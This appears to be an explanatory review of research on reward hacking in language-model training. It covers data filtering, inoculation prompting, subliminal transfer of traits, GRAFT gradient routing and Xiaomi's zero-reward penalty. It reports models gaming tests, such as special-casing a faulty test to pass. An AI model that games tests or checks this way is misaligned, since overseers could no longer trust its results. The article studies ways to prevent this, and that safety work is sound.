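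Filtering is harder during reinforcement learning than on a fixed dataset, where the cheats need to be identified only once. The model that writes the answers may already be in the habit of cheating, and it keeps producing new cheats and near-cheats that the filter has to catch. Khalifa and colleagues therefore recommend checking the data beforehand when a reliable check is feasible, and otherwise using a penalty during training.

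But cleaning the data doesn't fix the flaw in the reward. Two of Khalifa and colleagues' eight models discovered how to cheat without the contaminated examples, and Qwen3-4B went from almost no cheating to 79%. Clean data delay the discovery and may prevent it within a given training run, but cheating still earns as much reward once the model finds it.

### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

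In a 2025 experiment, researchers removed every cheat they could find from a fine-tuning dataset, and the resulting model still cheated more than before. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and a set of short programming problems. Each problem had several tests, one of them wrong, so the only way to pass them all was to write a special case for the wrong one.

To generate the data, the researchers gave the model a system prompt (a standing instruction) that urged it to pass the tests even if this required special cases. With this prompt, the model cheated 28% of the time. They drew ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and used a judge model and manual checks to remove any remaining answers that cheated. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers without the system prompt.

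On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model cheated more often than the original. When the researchers left the system prompt in place during fine-tuning, the same honest answers made the model cheat less. So the increase came from training on honest answers without the system prompt the model had been given when it wrote them.

The researchers attribute much of the effect to the reasoning before each program. The filter judged only the final program, so it could keep an answer whose reasoning considered cheating at length but ended honestly. Half of the kept answers mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one test was wrong. Fine-tuning taught the model to reason this way without being asked to, and on a new problem such reasoning could lead it to cheat.

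Another possible explanation is that the filter changed the mix of problems. When a model thinks about cheating on a problem where cheating comes naturally, it usually cheats, and the filter removes the answer. The model may also think about cheating where it is awkward to do, but then write an honest program, which the filter keeps. The data would then contain many examples of thinking about cheating, but few problems where such thoughts usually lead to cheating.

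Drawing ten answers per problem limits this effect. If the model cheats on a problem 80% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten answers is honest, so most such problems stay in the dataset. The choice of answers within each problem could still matter.

The result also depended on how much the model cheated initially. When the researchers fine-tuned other OpenAI models on the same data, cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had started with high rates. In every case, the model still cheated more than if the prompt had stayed in place. It seems that the honest endings reduce cheating while the reasoning increases it, and a model that already reasons this way has little more to learn from it.

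Fine-tuning on the programs alone would be a good test of this explanation, but the researchers had not tried it. The final dataset also had only 146 examples. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat.

*Inoculation prompting* uses the same mechanism in reverse. Engineers tell the model to cheat during training and remove the instruction afterwards. The instruction then accounts for the cheating, so training is less likely to make cheating a general habit. Anthropic's researchers found that this reduced the spread of misbehaviour from cheating to unrelated settings. The method's effect on cheating itself is less reliable. In the Qwen3-4B experiments, the model rarely cheated in some runs and almost always cheated in others. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, the method nearly eliminated cheating once the instruction was removed, but honest performance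 dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

A model can also pick up a trait from data that contain no visible trace of it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, and fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the rest. After this training, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

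The usual explanation is that the teacher and student start with the same weights. An update that makes the student write numbers more like the teacher's therefore tends to make it resemble the teacher in other ways.

Checking each list separately can't reliably prevent this, because the trait may be encoded in how often certain numbers occur across the whole dataset. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced each number in a set of lists with one drawn at random according to the teacher's frequencies. The random lists still transmitted 40% to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

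The effect is much weaker between different models. Tang and colleagues found a median gain of 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, but only 0.8 points when the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order. These medians cover only the students that gained more of the preference than any student in a control group. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar limit for abilities. A student that learned from a teacher's ordinary answers gained 16.8 points over its base model at counting letters, but a student from a different model family gained nothing.

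How engineers fine-tune the student also matters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and often when the student's system prompt differed between training and testing.

Feng and colleagues later found that the effect depends on how tightly training constrains the student, and doesn't require LoRA. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest LoRA add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that could change all its weights. Full fine-tuning needed far more data to transmit the preference. Penalising large weight changes and using more varied data also strengthened the effect.

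Other constraints may help. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a penalty that keeps the student's outputs close to its base model's and is strongest early in training. The penalty substantially reduced the transfer of traits while preserving much of what the student was meant to learn. Feng and colleagues' main penalties act on the weights instead, which may partly explain why their results differed.

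Most of these experiments involve harmless preferences such as a favourite animal, so they don't show how readily a tendency to cheat would pass through a filter. The risk is greatest when engineers train a model on answers from a closely related model, or from the same model under a different instruction. This may have contributed to the GPT-4o-mini result, since the effect was strongest when that model learned from its own data. The risk is lower when a model learns from fresh answers it wrote under the same prompt, because copying a fair sample of its own behaviour wouldn't change the model on average.

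### Confining the cheats to removable parameters

Screening and penalties both try to keep a model from learning to cheat. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, instead let the model learn it in a part that they can later delete. Their method, GRAFT, works as follows:

1. Add two sets of new parameters, called *retain* and *forget*, to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Both sets are active when the model writes its answers.
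2. If the detector doesn't flag an answer, use it to update both sets. If the detector flags it, update only the forget set, at double strength.
3. Alongside this, train the model with only the retain set active, usually on similar tasks without the loophole, so that it learns to work without the forget set.
4. After training, delete the forget set.

The effect on the retain set is the same as screening, because flagged answers neither update it nor count towards the baseline. But the whole model keeps cheating during training, unlike a learner whose replay buffer rejects experience that would teach it to cheat.

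Ward and colleagues suggest three ways this could help when the detector misses some cheats. First, a model that already gets rewards from detected cheats is less likely to explore others. Second, if the forget set also makes undetected cheats more likely, those cheats cause smaller updates. In a choice between two actions, for example, the update for the chosen one is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is its current probability, so raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9 makes the update nine times smaller. Third, what the model does learn from undetected cheats may end up mostly in the forget set, which already contains related features. The evidence for the second and third explanations is limited.

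They tested GRAFT with Qwen3-8B on Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle, after the same fine-tuning on o4-mini's answers. The detector recognized only one of three kinds of cheat. Penalizing that kind eliminated it, but the model still cheated in other ways on about 26% of tasks. With GRAFT, the full model used the detectable cheat on up to 38% of tasks, and deleting the forget set reduced cheating of all kinds to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzle where cheating was impossible, the remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before reinforcement learning. Training both sets on every answer and then deleting one left a cheating rate of about 22%, so the detector's routing contributed to the reduction.

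In a second experiment, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of which contained cheating. They compared GRAFT, which had labels for only a fifth of the cheats, with a perfect filter that removed them all. They then tested the models on 99 new tasks, with and without an instruction to subvert the intended solution.

| Training | Cheating when instructed to cheat |
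|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| All cheating examples removed | About 30% |
| GRAFT without routing | About 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

After training with the perfect filter, the model was as likely to cheat when asked as it had been before. This would be expected, since the filtered data contained neither cheating nor any reason to avoid it. When not told to cheat, models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so GRAFT had no clear advantage in that setting. Ward and colleagues did only one training run per method, and they note that ignoring a user's instruction isn't always desirable.

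GRAFT often does worse on the intended task than a penalty does. If the full model starts cheating on everything, it produces no honest answers to learn from. Some useful skills may also end up in the forget set and disappear with it. In six small test tasks, models trained with GRAFT cheated less than those trained with the other methods, but without the extra training in step 3, their performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of the six. GRAFT can also fail if the detected cheats have too little in common with the undetected ones.

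### Giving confirmed cheats a reward of zero

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi chose to penalise misbehaviour when training its largest model, which has about a trillion parameters. For most coding tasks, a second model examines groups of 16 attempts that include both passes and failures. If it confirms that a passing attempt relied on a leaked or outside solution, it resets that attempt's reward to zero before the training code computes the group's average.

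The cheat then counts as an ordinary failure, and the other attempts in its group determine how strongly training discourages it. Xiaomi's advantage calculation starts with the reward minus the group average, without dividing by the standard deviation. If 12 of the 16 attempts succeed honestly, a cheat gets an advantage of −0.75. If only one succeeds honestly, the cheat gets −0.06, and if none do, every reward is zero, so training does not discourage the cheat. The penalty is therefore weakest on the hardest tasks, where an honest attempt is least likely to succeed. A reward below zero would discourage cheating even in a group without honest successes.

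Confirmed cheats, which include only those the grader caught, stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. The reset wasn't the only safeguard, since Xiaomi had already removed leaked solutions from the training environments and used an agent to search for remaining loopholes until it could find no more. Without a comparison run, it's unclear how much the reset contributed.

Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi also trained the model on corrected cases of cheating from early experiments. The model had to identify what was wrong with its reasoning, rewrite that step and continue the task properly. The original mistake remained recognizable, so the examples showed both the temptation to cheat and a reason to reject it. Filtering out these cases would have removed both. Xiaomi reports that this training improved the model's alignment but gives no figures.
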